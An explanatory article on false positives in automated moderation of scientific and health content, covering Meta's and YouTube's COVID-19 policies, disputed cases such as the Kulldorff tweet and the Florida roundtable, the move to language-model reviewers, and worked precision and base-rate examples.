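# False positives of automated moderation on scientific and technical content

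## How platforms filter posts, and how scientific material gets caught

Content moderation means deciding what people may publish on an online service and how widely each item spreads. Social networks, video sites and the servers where researchers share unreviewed papers all use software for at least part of this work, because people post far more than any staff could check. The software sometimes misses material that breaks the rules and sometimes acts on material it should have left alone. The second kind of error is called a false positive.

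False positives on scientific and technical content occur when, for example, a health filter takes down a doctor's accurate post about a side effect, or a security filter blocks a programmer's sample of malicious code. No platform appears to publish an error rate specifically for scientific content, so the evidence has to come from appeals, transparency reports, audits and individual cases. Whether a removal counts as an error also depends on the standard used, since a platform can apply its own rule correctly and still remove a true statement.

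### From written rule to appeal

A moderation system starts with a written rule. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy*, for instance, forbids medical claims that contradict the guidance of local health authorities and carry a serious risk of grave harm. Because software cannot apply such a rule directly, companies usually train a classifier, a program that scores each post for how likely it is to break the rule. The classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. The company then picks a threshold, the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also more innocent posts. Many posts are never reviewed by a person, but a company can set several thresholds so that the system immediately removes posts with very high scores and either sends those with middling scores to a human reviewer or only reduces their reach.

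The actions differ a good deal in severity:

- Removal takes the post off the service.
- Demotion leaves the post up but shows it to fewer people, usually by lowering the score that decides its place in each user's feed.
- A label adds a notice or a link, and in stronger versions a screen that readers must click through.
- A hold keeps the post out of sight until a person or a further check clears it.
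- Suspension falls on the whole account, for a time or for good.

After a removal, YouTube emails the uploader. A first offence usually brings a warning without a penalty, and the warning expires after 90 days if the uploader takes a training course. If the uploader breaks the same policy again within those 90 days, the channel gets a strike, and repeated violations can get the channel terminated. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, lets people appeal most decisions and also restores some posts without an appeal when it finds the mistake itself, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. Demotion is harder to contest because an author who gets no notice sees only a drop in views, which looks much like normal daily variation.

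### Spam filters and misinformation filters

Spam filters act on behaviour and form. Meta (2026) gives two examples from its newer systems for catching scams and stolen accounts. One system stopped an account takeover by linking a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits, each harmless on its own. Another identified a fake shop from a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Neither detection required checking whether a claim was true. Such filters catch scientists for reasons unrelated to their science, such as posting one link in many groups. YouTube may remove a link simply because it cannot verify that the link is safe.

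Misinformation filters judge claims, which are harder to define in a rule than conduct such as fraud or running fake accounts, which Meta covers under separate policies. Meta acknowledges in its *Misinformation* policy that it cannot list every forbidden statement, partly because "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". For health claims, it keeps a narrower list and relies on outside authorities to say what is false. The filter must then determine whether a post makes one of the listed claims or discusses, tests or rebuts it.

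### One post in Meta's COVID-19 system

Meta's moderation of COVID-19 posts is unusually well documented because in 2022 the company asked its Oversight Board, which it set up to review its moderation decisions, whether to continue the same approach. In 2021, a cardiologist might have posted a chart of heart inflammation in teenage boys after vaccination, with a comment that the vaccine causes it.

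According to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion 2022-01, Removal of COVID-19 misinformation* (2023), Meta's written rule was to remove a claim if there was a public health emergency, the claim was false, and it was likely to contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm. About 80 claims met all three conditions, ranging from denials that the disease existed to the idea that vaccines make people magnetic. In its request to the Board, Meta (2022) called the policy an extraordinary step because it had never before removed whole categories of false claims worldwide.

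Meta relied on public health authorities to judge whether claims were true, but it often chose which claims they assessed. In correspondence that the Board reviewed, Meta asked a health authority to assess claims circulating on its platforms, including the claim that COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks. The authority replied that no evidence supported this. It also noted reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, especially in male adolescents and young adults, and warned that unfounded fear of heart attacks or other heart conditions could lead people to refuse the vaccine. A ban on the heart-attack claim would not cover the imagined cardiologist's post, provided that whoever or whatever applied the ban could distinguish myocarditis from heart attacks.

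Meta had trained classifiers in 19 languages to find likely violations, supported by human moderators and internal specialist teams. The moderators' guidelines made exceptions for political statements about mandates, jokes, accounts of a named person's experience, questions, and expressions of uncertainty. "Do vaccines cause autism?" was acceptable, for example. None of the exceptions that the Board lists covers a flat statement of a research result. A cardiologist who asked whether the vaccine causes myocarditis was therefore better protected under the guidelines than one who said that it does.

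If Meta removed the post, the cardiologist could press a button to disagree, but Meta did not promise to review the appeal. It reviewed some appeals when it had capacity, so its figure of 1.3 million restored posts out of 27 million removals reflects only the appeals it assessed.

Machine-learning tools also screened posts that matched none of the 80 claims. They queued those likely to be misinformation for independent fact-checking organisations, with viral posts first. While a post waited, Meta might show it lower in people's feeds, especially if it was spreading fast. Fact-checkers never reached the overwhelming majority of the queue. Meta also told the Board that most posts in the queue were not false, but supplied no evidence.

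If Meta was right that most queued posts were not false, the software that filled the queue was wrong more often than not, and some posts lost reach based only on its prediction. A loose threshold for queueing posts makes sense if waiting does no harm, but here a post could lose reach during the hours when most people would have seen it. Meta said only that queued posts may lose reach, so its statements do not show that most did. The posts that were "not false" would also have included plenty of opinion and chatter alongside any expert material.

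When false claims about a crisis surged and fact-checkers fell behind, Meta could demote at scale any claims that fact-checkers had already rated repeatedly. This was less precise than reviewing individual posts, because people judged only the claim and software decided which posts made it.

When a fact-checker reviewed a post, Meta's response depended on the rating. Meta put a warning screen over posts rated "false" or "altered". In the 90 days before 9 December 2022, 10% of Facebook users and 43% of Instagram users uncovered such posts, so on Facebook the screen came fairly close to hiding them. Posts rated "partly false" or "missing context" got a lighter label. Meta did not normally demote posts for missing context, but it made an exception for COVID-19. The exception matters for scientific material because a correct finding posted without its caveats can be incomplete.

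The effect of a demotion on any one post was hard to predict because Meta lowered the post's ranking score instead of cutting its views by a fixed percentage. How many people saw the post still depended on the scores of everything else in their feeds. People who engaged regularly with a popular page might still see its posts, so a little-known researcher trying to reach strangers probably stood to lose more views.

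Users who wanted to dispute a label had to appeal to the fact-checker who had rated the post. Simon Wood, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told the Board he was concerned that fact-checkers lacked the technical knowledge to assess complex scientific papers. The Board asked Meta to send appeals to a different fact-checker. Meta refused, arguing that fact-checkers' limited time was better spent on viral posts than on each other's ratings, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*. Meta had already made appeals easier to file in December 2022, when it let individual users dispute a rating in the app by giving a reason and a link to a source, instead of having to email the fact-checker.

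Meta attached some labels to any post that a classifier recognised as being about COVID-19, whether or not the post was true. One label warned that some unapproved treatments may cause serious harm, so a post sharing a trial paper could get the same warning as one promoting a quack remedy. Meta later compared users who saw these labels without limit with groups who saw fewer or none. It found no statistically significant increase in COVID-19 misinformation when labels were reduced or removed, and stopped using them.

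Penalties accumulated on each account. A removal, or a rating of "false" or "altered", added a strike. The account was no longer recommended and lost the ability to earn money, and after a certain number of strikes, visitors to a page or group saw a pop-up saying that it had shared misinformation. Meta does not publish the thresholds for repeated misinformation. The strike system puts specialists who regularly write about one subject at a disadvantage, because a filter that wrongly flags one post on myocarditis is likely to flag the next.

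The World Health Organization ended the global emergency on 5 May 2023. Meta then ended worldwide removal and continued enforcement only in countries that still had a declared emergency, and only for posts that someone brought to its attention. The Board had asked Meta to review each of the 80 claims, which would have shown whether any of them no longer counted as false. Meta declined because the emergency that had prompted the request was over.

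### The rules in late 2026

Meta still removes a list of claims about vaccines, including that they cause autism or sudden infant death and that they are toxic or dangerous. It also removes promotion of harmful miracle cures such as bleach, and it keeps the clause on public health emergencies. Taken literally, a ban on calling vaccines dangerous would catch a paper on a real side effect. The condition at the head of the list protects such a paper, because it requires that health authorities have found the claim false and likely to lead directly to people refusing a vaccine. The list also has an exception that seems to reflect experience from the pandemic, allowing people to say that the COVID-19, flu and malaria vaccines do not stop someone from catching the disease.

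Meta has also substantially changed how it limits the reach of posts it doesn't remove. Futurism, citing the newsletter Platformer, reported that in early 2025 Meta switched off the machine-learning tools that had limited the spread of suspected hoaxes. According to internal documents, the tools were over 90% effective against viral misinformation. Meta's head of global policy wrote that the company had been demoting "too much content that our systems predict might violate our standards", and that it would drop most of these demotions and require greater confidence for the rest. These changes make both hoaxes and posts like the cardiologist's less likely to lose reach because of an uncertain prediction.

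In the United States, Meta has replaced fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which volunteers write short additions to misleading posts. A note appears only if people from different political camps agree on it. Mündges (2026) reports in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that 1.4 million contributors had produced a little over 50,000 notes after a year and a half, which is tiny compared with the volume of posts. Elsewhere, fact-checkers still rate content. In September 2026, Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries, and Bell (2026) reports in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company is suggesting its work with fact-checkers could end. The Oversight Board wants Meta to keep both fact-checking and Community Notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to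 replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

X, then called Twitter, had already dropped its COVID-19 misinformation policy in November 2022, after removing more than 11,000 accounts under it, the trade publication MM+M reported. That system had worked much like Meta's, with bots flagging posts and human moderators reviewing them. X also has Community Notes, and Mündges says around 10% of the notes written there ever appear.

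YouTube has retired the last of its separate COVID-19 rules, but its general medical policy still covers every vaccine now approved and in use. It bars claims that vaccines cause chronic side effects, except for rare ones that health authorities recognise. A researcher who reports a new long-term side effect therefore breaches the policy until an authority accepts the finding, and possibly for a while after, because YouTube warns that its policies may lag behind new guidance. YouTube says it "may" make an exception for scientific and educational content, including discussion of the results of a specific medical study. It looks for context in the video, audio, title or description, so a short clip from a conference talk can fail to qualify even if the full lecture would.

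### Language models as reviewers

A person or an AI system has to read for that context, and Meta is relying less and less on people to do it. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the company had long used AI to detect spam and abuse while paying contractors to review posts by hand. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on those contractors and more on newer AI systems. It promised to keep people on the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts, and said its rules would not change.

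By June, large language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to humans at Meta, and the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year (The Decoder, *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times report). Hutchinson (2026) also reports Meta's figure of one half, but the headline, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, presents a share of review work as a share of jobs.

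This could help or hurt scientific posts. Older classifiers handle satire and changing language poorly, and a language model is more likely to recognize that a post reports a study or rebuts a myth. Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10% more violations, but those figures cover its content policies in general. A system can improve on average while getting worse on rare material such as medical research. Staff have complained that the models block or hide harmless posts, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

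The models also learned partly from past human decisions on appeals. Those decisions are a sensible source of corrections, but they include few examples of the kinds of mistakes that reviewers rarely considered. If reviewers never reached the cardiologist's appeal, the model had no ruling on it to learn from.

Some wrongful removals result from software bugs rather than human or automated judgement. The number of false positives on Meta's platforms more than doubled for a very brief period in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to a bug.

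## What counts as a false positive when the science is disputed

When a bug takes down posts that a platform's rules allow, nobody disputes that the removals were mistakes. The question gets harder when the software works as intended but the rule may be wrong, or when researchers have not settled whether the post was true. Three terms keep these situations apart:

- An enforcement error is action against a post that did not break the platform's own rule.
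- A policy error is action that applied the rule correctly to a post that was accurate or scientifically defensible at the time.
- A later-vindicated claim lacked good support when the platform suppressed it and gained that support afterwards.

The same post can fall under any of these headings, depending on the wording of the rule and the date. If Meta had removed the imagined cardiologist's post about myocarditis under its ban on the heart-attack claim, it would have made an enforcement error. But the health authority's reply to Meta also mentioned other heart conditions, and a hurried reader could easily have turned the reply into a ban on claims that the vaccines cause any heart condition. Removing the post would then have followed the rule but been a policy error.

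In late June 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration added a warning about myocarditis to its information on the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. If a cardiologist had posted that February that the vaccines caused myocarditis, based on one or two patients, the evidence would not yet have supported the post, and it would count as a later-vindicated claim. The same post would have been accurate in July. Citing official data did not always prevent a label. City Journal reported that Twitter labelled as misleading a June 2021 tweet in which the epidemiologist Tracy Beth Hoeg cited government figures on myocarditis.

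An appeal can usually correct only an enforcement error, because the reviewer applies the same rule again. A company that measures its mistakes by successful appeals will therefore record policy errors as correct decisions. Moderating a claim that is later vindicated is hard to call an error, since a platform that acts on the best evidence of the day may just be unlucky. These cases still matter, because the first person to notice a real side effect usually has weak evidence for it.

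### A filter that never misapplies its rule

Suppose that in the spring of 2020 a company ran a filter in the United States that removed every post contradicting the national health authority's current advice. It left everything else up, including jokes and quotations.

Until the start of April, US health officials told healthy people that they did not need masks. On 3 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, began recommending cloth face coverings in public. On 2 April, the filter would have removed an engineer's post urging everyone to cover their face on the bus. On 4 April, it would have left that post up and removed a doctor's post telling healthy people they did not need to. None of these decisions would have been an enforcement error.

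Very little new evidence about cloth and droplets can have arrived in 48 hours, so if the engineer's post was defensible on 4 April, it was almost certainly defensible on 2 April, and removing it was a policy error. Two auditors could both count correctly and still disagree about how many such errors there were. One who checked each removal against the advice in force that day would find no errors, while one who checked the March removals against April's advice would count every deleted pro-mask post as a false positive.

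One reason not to use official advice as a test of truth is that, as a defender of the filter could point out, advice can change for good reasons while the facts stay the same. Officials in early 2020 also wanted to keep scarce medical masks for hospital staff, so perhaps both sets of advice were reasonable when they were given. Whether "Do not buy masks" is a good recommendation depends partly on supplies and priorities. Someone could have accepted it in March 2020 and still posted that masks reduce transmission, which is a claim about the physical world, and a filter tied to official advice might well have removed the post.

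When advice changes, a classifier trained on posts labelled under the old advice will keep removing the wrong ones until someone retrains it. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, followed a team of data scientists as it built a misinformation detector. The team's dataset contained about 13,000 claims from 115 fact-checking organisations, which had rated 95% of them as misinformation. Developers use labels like these both to train a model and to test it, so its measured accuracy is how often it agrees with fact-checkers, even when they are wrong.

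### Kulldorff's tweet

In March 2021 a Twitter user asked Martin Kulldorff whether everyone needed a COVID-19 vaccine. Kulldorff was then a professor at Harvard Medical School and had spent 20 years researching infectious diseases and contributing to the US vaccine safety monitoring system, according to Undark's *Did the Battle Against ‘Misinformation’ Go Too Far?* (2024). He answered no, writing that the vaccines were important for older people at high risk and those who cared for them, but not for children or people who had already had the disease. Twitter labelled the tweet misleading, linked to an explanation of why health officials recommended vaccination for most people, and limited likes and retweets.

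In internal Twitter emails, a moderator accused Kulldorff of sharing "false information" in a tweet. The journalist David Zweig, whose account of the emails appears in Reason's *Under Government Pressure, Twitter Suppressed Truthful Speech About COVID-19*, concluded that the moderators called the tweet false only because it differed from CDC guidelines. He also noted that it matched vaccine policy in many other countries.

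Whether this was an enforcement error depends on what Twitter's rule prohibited. If it prohibited contradicting official guidance, the moderator applied it correctly. If it prohibited false statements of fact, the label is hard to defend, because "need" is a judgement about whether a benefit outweighs a risk. Researchers could measure facts relevant to that judgement, such as how long infection protects a person and how ill children become, but not how large a benefit has to be before someone "needs" it. The tweet was also closer to US practice on children than the label suggested, because in March 2021 regulators had not authorised any COVID-19 vaccine for people under 16.

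Kulldorff's advice put him outside the mainstream of his field, as Undark notes, but the policies of other countries are fairly good evidence that competent people could reach the same conclusion from the same data. The label was a policy error if the standard is whether a position is defensible, but correct if the standard is agreement with the CDC.

It is also uncertain which question the tweet was answering. *Dr. Martin Kulldorff*, from the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America, gives a narrower version of the question, about young people and people who had already been infected. "No" means something different in reply to each version, and a moderator or classifier with only the reply can't determine which meaning was intended.

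The CDC has since edited its COVID-19 vaccine guidance, as CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *A vaccine injury initiative, a contested hepatitis B trial*. Such edits don't vindicate earlier dissent from the guidance, because by then most people had some immunity and the agency had different leaders. Only data about conditions in March 2021 could show what a 40-year-old with a past infection should have done at that time.

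### The Florida roundtable

On 18 March 2021 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, held a public discussion of the pandemic with Kulldorff and three other scientists: Jay Bhattacharya and Scott Atlas of Stanford and Sunetra Gupta of Oxford. YouTube removed the video in early April. According to KFF Health News' *Censorship or Misinformation?*, YouTube cited four passages about children and masks. In them, DeSantis asked whether children needed masks in school, Kulldorff said they needed them neither for their own protection nor for other people's, Bhattacharya said that masking children did not help with the spread of disease, and Atlas said there was no scientific rationale for masks in schools.

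YouTube's stated reason was that the video contradicted "the consensus of local and global health authorities" on whether masks prevent the spread of COVID-19. The CDC recommended masks from the age of two, but the World Health Organization had advised in August 2020 that children aged five and under should not have to wear them. There was therefore no consensus on masks for children aged two to five, though the panel's statements went well beyond that age group.

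KFF Health News judged that the panel had made a factual mistake. It cited a CDC laboratory study in which masks blocked particles from coughs, research finding almost as much virus in children's airways as in adults', and studies of schools with high mask use and little transmission. This evidence refutes Atlas, because it shows that a rationale existed. The evidence against Bhattacharya is weaker, because schools that enforced masks may also have taken other precautions, and the studies as described do not separate the effects. Kulldorff's remark was partly a factual claim and partly advice. So one removal covered a false statement, an overconfident one and a recommendation that people could reasonably disagree with.

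The discussion lasted almost two hours and covered much else, including lockdowns. Someone who thinks all four passages deserved action might still count the rest of the video as wrongly suppressed, so the number of false positives depends on whether one counts videos or claims.

An enforcement error is possible here as well. YouTube said at the time that it made exceptions for videos with enough educational or scientific context, and it evidently decided that a panel of professors did not provide enough. The current policy also exempts content in the public interest, including "debates over ongoing government actions", an exception missing from an earlier version. That exception would fit a governor's roundtable well. YouTube could defend the removal under its 2021 rule, but removing the same statements would be much harder to defend under the current one.

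### The laboratory origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, Facebook began removing posts saying that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a running post by the company's vice-president for integrity, lists this among several claims that Facebook described as debunked after consulting the WHO and other health organisations. On 26 May, Facebook dropped the ban "in light of ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19".

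Reports of the reversal often described the ban as broader than Facebook's published wording. AFP's *Facebook reverses ban on content suggesting Covid-19 is man-made* (2021), for example, describes a ban on posts suggesting that the virus emerged from a laboratory. But a virus can come from a laboratory without being man-made, if researchers collect a natural virus from bats, store it and accidentally let it escape. Under Facebook's published wording, removing a post about such an accident was an enforcement error, while removing a post about a deliberately engineered virus was not. Neither of Facebook's announcements gives the number of posts removed under the ban or how many of them concerned an accident.

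The origin claim has not so far been vindicated, although people sometimes cite this case as the standard example of a suppressed truth. Facebook's reversal did not confirm the claim, because the company said only that investigations were continuing, and the matter is still unsettled. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, Anthony Fauci, formerly the government's leading infectious disease specialist, declined more than 100 times to answer questions, according to the technology blog Techdirt. Facebook was wrong to call the claim "debunked", since nobody had carried out an investigation capable of ruling it out.

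The ban also fit poorly with the condition of imminent physical harm in Meta's emergency rule. A false cure clearly meets that condition, but a belief about where a virus came from does not make anyone more likely to catch it. An advocacy group told the Oversight Board that people had scapegoated Asian Americans for bringing the virus to the United States, which could lead to violence, but Facebook did not make that argument in its announcement. The Board later asked Meta to explain how each category of banned claim contributed to harm.

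Using an authority as the standard of truth also makes it awkward to moderate criticism of that authority. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount that, during the dispute over the virus's origin, Facebook's software wrongly labelled a news article critical of the WHO as misinformation. The company corrected the label after the outlet complained, but a critic with less reach might not have been heard.

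### True statistics and false conclusions

Suppose a million people, of whom 10,000 would normally die in a year, receive a harmless injection. About 190 of them will die within a week anyway. A post stating that 190 people died within a week of the injection would be accurate, but readers could wrongly infer that the injection killed them.

Anyone can submit a report to the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), and the system does not confirm that a vaccine caused the event, as Techdirt explains in its coverage of anti-vaccine groups. A classifier that reacts to the number of reported deaths will flag a campaigner's post that presents it as a death toll, but also a pharmacologist's post that compares it with the number of deaths expected without any vaccine, which is how researchers look for a real signal.

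Facebook's "missing context" label covers content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it", as quoted in the essay *Viral Suppression*. The essay describes a dispute over a Lead Stories fact-check of an article about a vaccine trial. In reply, a defender of the label pointed out that people were using the article as proof that the whole trial was fraudulent. That is a reason for concern, but the article's author could not control how strangers used it.

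A post can contain only true statements and still mislead readers. If the standard is whether each sentence is true, any action against such a post is a false positive. If the standard is whether readers are likely to come away with a false belief, the action may be correct. The broader standard is reasonable in principle because implication can mislead as effectively as a lie, but it requires moderators to predict what readers will infer. One way to limit errors is to ask whether added context would correct the false impression. If it would, a note can be enough, and removing an accurate figure is a policy error.

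A standard based on behaviour goes further, because it can treat accurate content as a violation. In 2021 the Virality Project, a monitoring effort led by Stanford, flagged to Twitter "true content which might promote vaccine hesitancy", according to Reason's summary of emails released by the journalist Matt Taibbi. Flagging content does not mean that Twitter removed it, and the released emails are only a selection. But under a rule written in those terms, a careful paper on a real side effect would be a worse violation than a crude rumour, because more people would believe it.

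### Minority views and refuted claims

A contested finding is a result on which qualified researchers disagree at the time of posting, and a minority view is a position that few of them hold. Neither term implies that a claim is right or wrong. A minority view rests on evidence if its supporters can point to data that their opponents also accept and can name a result that would change their own minds. A claim is refuted when independent groups have looked for the effect, using methods good enough to detect it, without finding it.

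The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism has been refuted. According to The Conversation, it grew out of a 1998 study that other researchers have since discredited. CSPI, a US consumer group, points to decades of strong research against the claim in *Vaccines don’t cause autism. Here’s how we know* (2026). Kulldorff's position that people with a past infection did not need a vaccine was a minority view. His opponents agreed that infection gives some protection but disagreed with him about how much, for how long and what to advise.

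Rejection by the majority does not put a view in either category. Supporters of unpopular ideas often cite Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues dismissed his evidence that handwashing saved mothers from fatal infections. Science-Based Medicine, a site that criticises medical pseudoscience, calls this the "Semmelweis gambit". It applied the term to a supporter of the Great Barrington Declaration, the October 2020 document in which Kulldorff, Gupta and Bhattacharya argued for ending lockdowns and protecting only the most vulnerable. The criticism is logically fair, because the majority also rejected many people who were wrong. But it does not show that any particular minority view is wrong, which depends on the evidence.

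The distinction between a minority view and a refuted claim is unreliable in several situations. A refutation applies to one precise claim, but posts and rules are loosely worded, so "no evidence of heart attacks" can become "no heart problems". Early in an outbreak, there may have been no time to test anything, and an unsupported claim can be mistaken for a refuted one. Speech can also be mixed, as when the Florida panel moved from defensible advice to overstatement within a sentence or two.

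The line also fails when someone demands proof that an effect can never occur. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the CDC changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. The agency argued that studies had not ruled this out. No study can rule out every possible effect in every child, so this reasoning would reopen any refuted claim. Funk's *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* (2026) reported that after a further revision in July 2026, the site still described the statement that vaccines do not cause autism as not evidence-based.

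### The argument for deferring to health authorities

Meta and YouTube both made health authorities their standard of truth, and their reasons were not foolish. The Oversight Board, which accepted Meta's approach for the duration of the emergency, gives most of the material for the case. It can be set out as follows:

1. Health authorities are usually right about health claims, and more often right than the people who contradict them.
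2. Platforms cannot judge the science themselves.
3. In an emergency, false health claims can kill people before any slower method can correct them.
4. Therefore, in an emergency, platforms should remove what health authorities find to be false and dangerous.

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that authorities make mistakes. Meta had to change its position on at least two of its roughly 80 banned claims, one about the origin of the virus and one about its mortality rate. Those two reversals don't give an error rate, because Meta told the Board that it had never asked the authorities to re-evaluate the claims. Many of the claims were also easy to judge, and an authority that correctly denies that vaccines make people magnetic may still be unreliable on questions that divide specialists. Defenders can reply that platforms see far more claims like the magnetism one than claims about frontier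 science, so a standard that works on easy claims still handles most cases. That seems right, but it supports deference only on the easy claims, and expert material is concentrated among the hard ones.

A more serious objection, raised by events since 2025, is that under a rule of pure deference a change of government can turn a violation into official truth without any new experiment. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist, dismissed every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory board and appointed replacements who included prominent vaccine sceptics, according to Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*. A Massachusetts pediatrician who had relied on the agency for 30 years told Brown that it had become "a completely unreputable source of information". In August 2026 the administration was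 carrying out a presidential order on childhood vaccines, which Donald Trump blamed for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had found no evidence of a link, according to Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. Bhattacharya, whose remarks helped to get the Florida video removed, became director of the US National Institutes of Health in 2025.

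YouTube's policy used to measure claims against guidance from local health authorities or the WHO, but it now mentions only local authorities. It still lists the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content. If the CDC is the local authority for an American uploader, a literal reading of the rule no longer clearly supports that example, and might even prohibit a pediatrician from saying that vaccines do not cause autism. YouTube may have kept the ban on scientific grounds, or its policy may be lagging behind the guidance, as it warns can happen. Either way, the justification for the ban is the scientific evidence rather than deference to the CDC.

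One reply is to require agreement among several independent bodies, such as the WHO, other countries' agencies and medical societies. This would protect a platform against the capture of any one of them. It would also have spared Kulldorff's tweet, if Zweig is right about other countries' policies. But someone at the platform would have to decide which bodies count and when they agree, and under premise 2 platforms are unfit to make that kind of scientific judgement.

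One objection to premise 2 is that platforms already make such judgements. Meta chose which claims to send to the authorities and how broadly each ban applied. But choosing a question takes less expertise than answering it, so a weaker version of the premise still holds, that platforms should not make the final decision on scientific questions. This version does not specify who should. The Board wanted Meta to consult immunologists, virologists, experts on free expression and dissenting scientists, at least after the first rush of the emergency. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues add that fact-checkers have their own biases and commercial interests, but insist that this is not an attack on expertise. Platforms can also leave contested posts up, which does not require deciding who is right.

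Premise 3 is well supported on the question of harm. The Conversation points out that countries with stronger movements against the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine had more whooping cough in the late twentieth century, although that comparison predates social media and doesn't measure the effects of moderation. Several groups told the Board that while people were dying in large numbers, any mistakes should be on the side of saving lives. But removing a true warning can also lead to deaths, and in March 2020 the imaginary filter would have deleted advice to wear masks. How to weigh the two kinds of mistake is a separate problem.

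It is less certain that removal prevents the harm. Experts told the Board that the amount of misinformation on Meta's platforms fell substantially after removals began. David Broniatowski of George Washington University, who led a study of Facebook's policy, told Undark that the company had removed a lot of anti-vaccine content but that people shifted their attention to what remained. Both can be true, but Broniatowski's finding matters more for premise 3, because deaths depend on what people read and believe rather than on how many posts exist. The Board also accepted a single authority's word only as a temporary measure, but the WHO's emergency declaration for COVID-19 lasted more than three years, long enough to consult all the experts the Board had in mind.

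Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only claims that authorities have found to be false and dangerous, which is roughly what Meta's written rule covers. YouTube's rule is wider because it covers content that contradicts guidance, which includes recommendations about who should get a vaccine or at what age a child should wear a mask. An authority's skill in establishing facts gives it less of an advantage on such recommendations, because two countries with the same data can recommend different things without either being mistaken.

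## Error rates, precision and base rates

A company needs a standard for its filter before it can count the filter's mistakes. Platforms nearly always use their own rules as that standard, so their published error rates leave out policy errors.

A filter either acts on a post or leaves it alone, and the post either breaks the rule or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes:

| | Post breaks the rule | Post is acceptable |
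|---|---|---|
| Filter acts | True positive | False positive |
| Filter leaves it alone | False negative | True negative |

The usual measures are all fractions made from these four counts:

- False positive rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true negatives). This is the share of acceptable posts that the filter wrongly acts on.
- Recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives). This is the share of violations that the filter catches.
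- Precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives). This is the share of the filter's actions that were right.
- Accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all posts.

A doctor about to publish an acceptable post would want to know the filter's false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable posts it removes. Someone reviewing removed posts would want to know its precision, the share of those posts that were removed correctly. The two measures can differ enormously for the same filter.

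### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 2% of 1,000,000 posts, or 20,000, break the rules. A filter catches 90% of these violations, or 18,000, and wrongly flags 1% of the 980,000 acceptable posts, or 9,800. Of its 27,800 flags, 18,000 are correct, so its precision is about 65%.

A filter that wrongly flags only one acceptable post in a hundred is wrong in more than a third of its flags, because acceptable posts outnumber violations by 49 to 1. The filter's 98.8% accuracy hides this problem. A filter that flagged nothing would still score 98%, because it would be right about every acceptable post.

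Precision depends on the base rate, the share of all posts that really are violations:

Precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

If recall stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 1%, a change in the base rate alone has these effects:

| Base rate | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
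| 20% | 180,000 | 8,000 | 96% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 9,980 | 15% |

A filter that works well when false claims are common will thus have much lower precision when they become less common, even if the software hasn't changed. The same effect makes laboratory results hard to apply to a real feed. In the dataset that Domínguez Hernández and colleagues described, fact-checkers had rated 95% of the claims as misinformation. The invented filter would have a precision of 99.9% on a dataset like that.

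### A high error rate inside a low average

Now suppose that experts wrote 5,000 of the acceptable posts and that the filter wrongly flags 400 of these (8%), perhaps because they use the same vocabulary as the false claims. The other 9,400 wrong flags fall on 975,000 posts by everyone else, a rate of just under 1%. The overall false positive rate is still 1%, and expert posts make up only about 4% of the wrong flags, but an expert's post is about eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as anyone else's.

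A company that tracks only averages would have little reason to notice if its filter wrongly flagged 8% of experts' acceptable posts. Cutting that rate to 1% would raise overall precision only from 64.7% to 65.6%. A random sample of 1,000 flagged posts would include only about 14 wrongly flagged expert posts. Sampling 1,000 acceptable posts by experts would be far more efficient, since the filter would have flagged about 80 of them. The company would first have to decide who counts as an expert, which may be one reason nobody seems to publish an error rate for experts.

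When a group seldom breaks the rules, most flags on its posts can be mistakes even if the filter has no particular difficulty with them. Suppose experts wrote 5,000 acceptable posts and 20 that broke the rules, and the filter caught 18 of the 20. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 50 acceptable posts, so only about a quarter of its flags on experts would be correct. At a rate of 8%, only 18 of its 418 flags would be correct.

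### TikTok's 2.5 million

TikTok reported removing about 112 million pieces of content in the EU between July and December 2025. Its automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and 97.6% of automated decisions were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If 97.6% is precision as defined above, roughly 2.5 million of about 105 million automated removals were wrong (112 million × 0.938 × 0.024).

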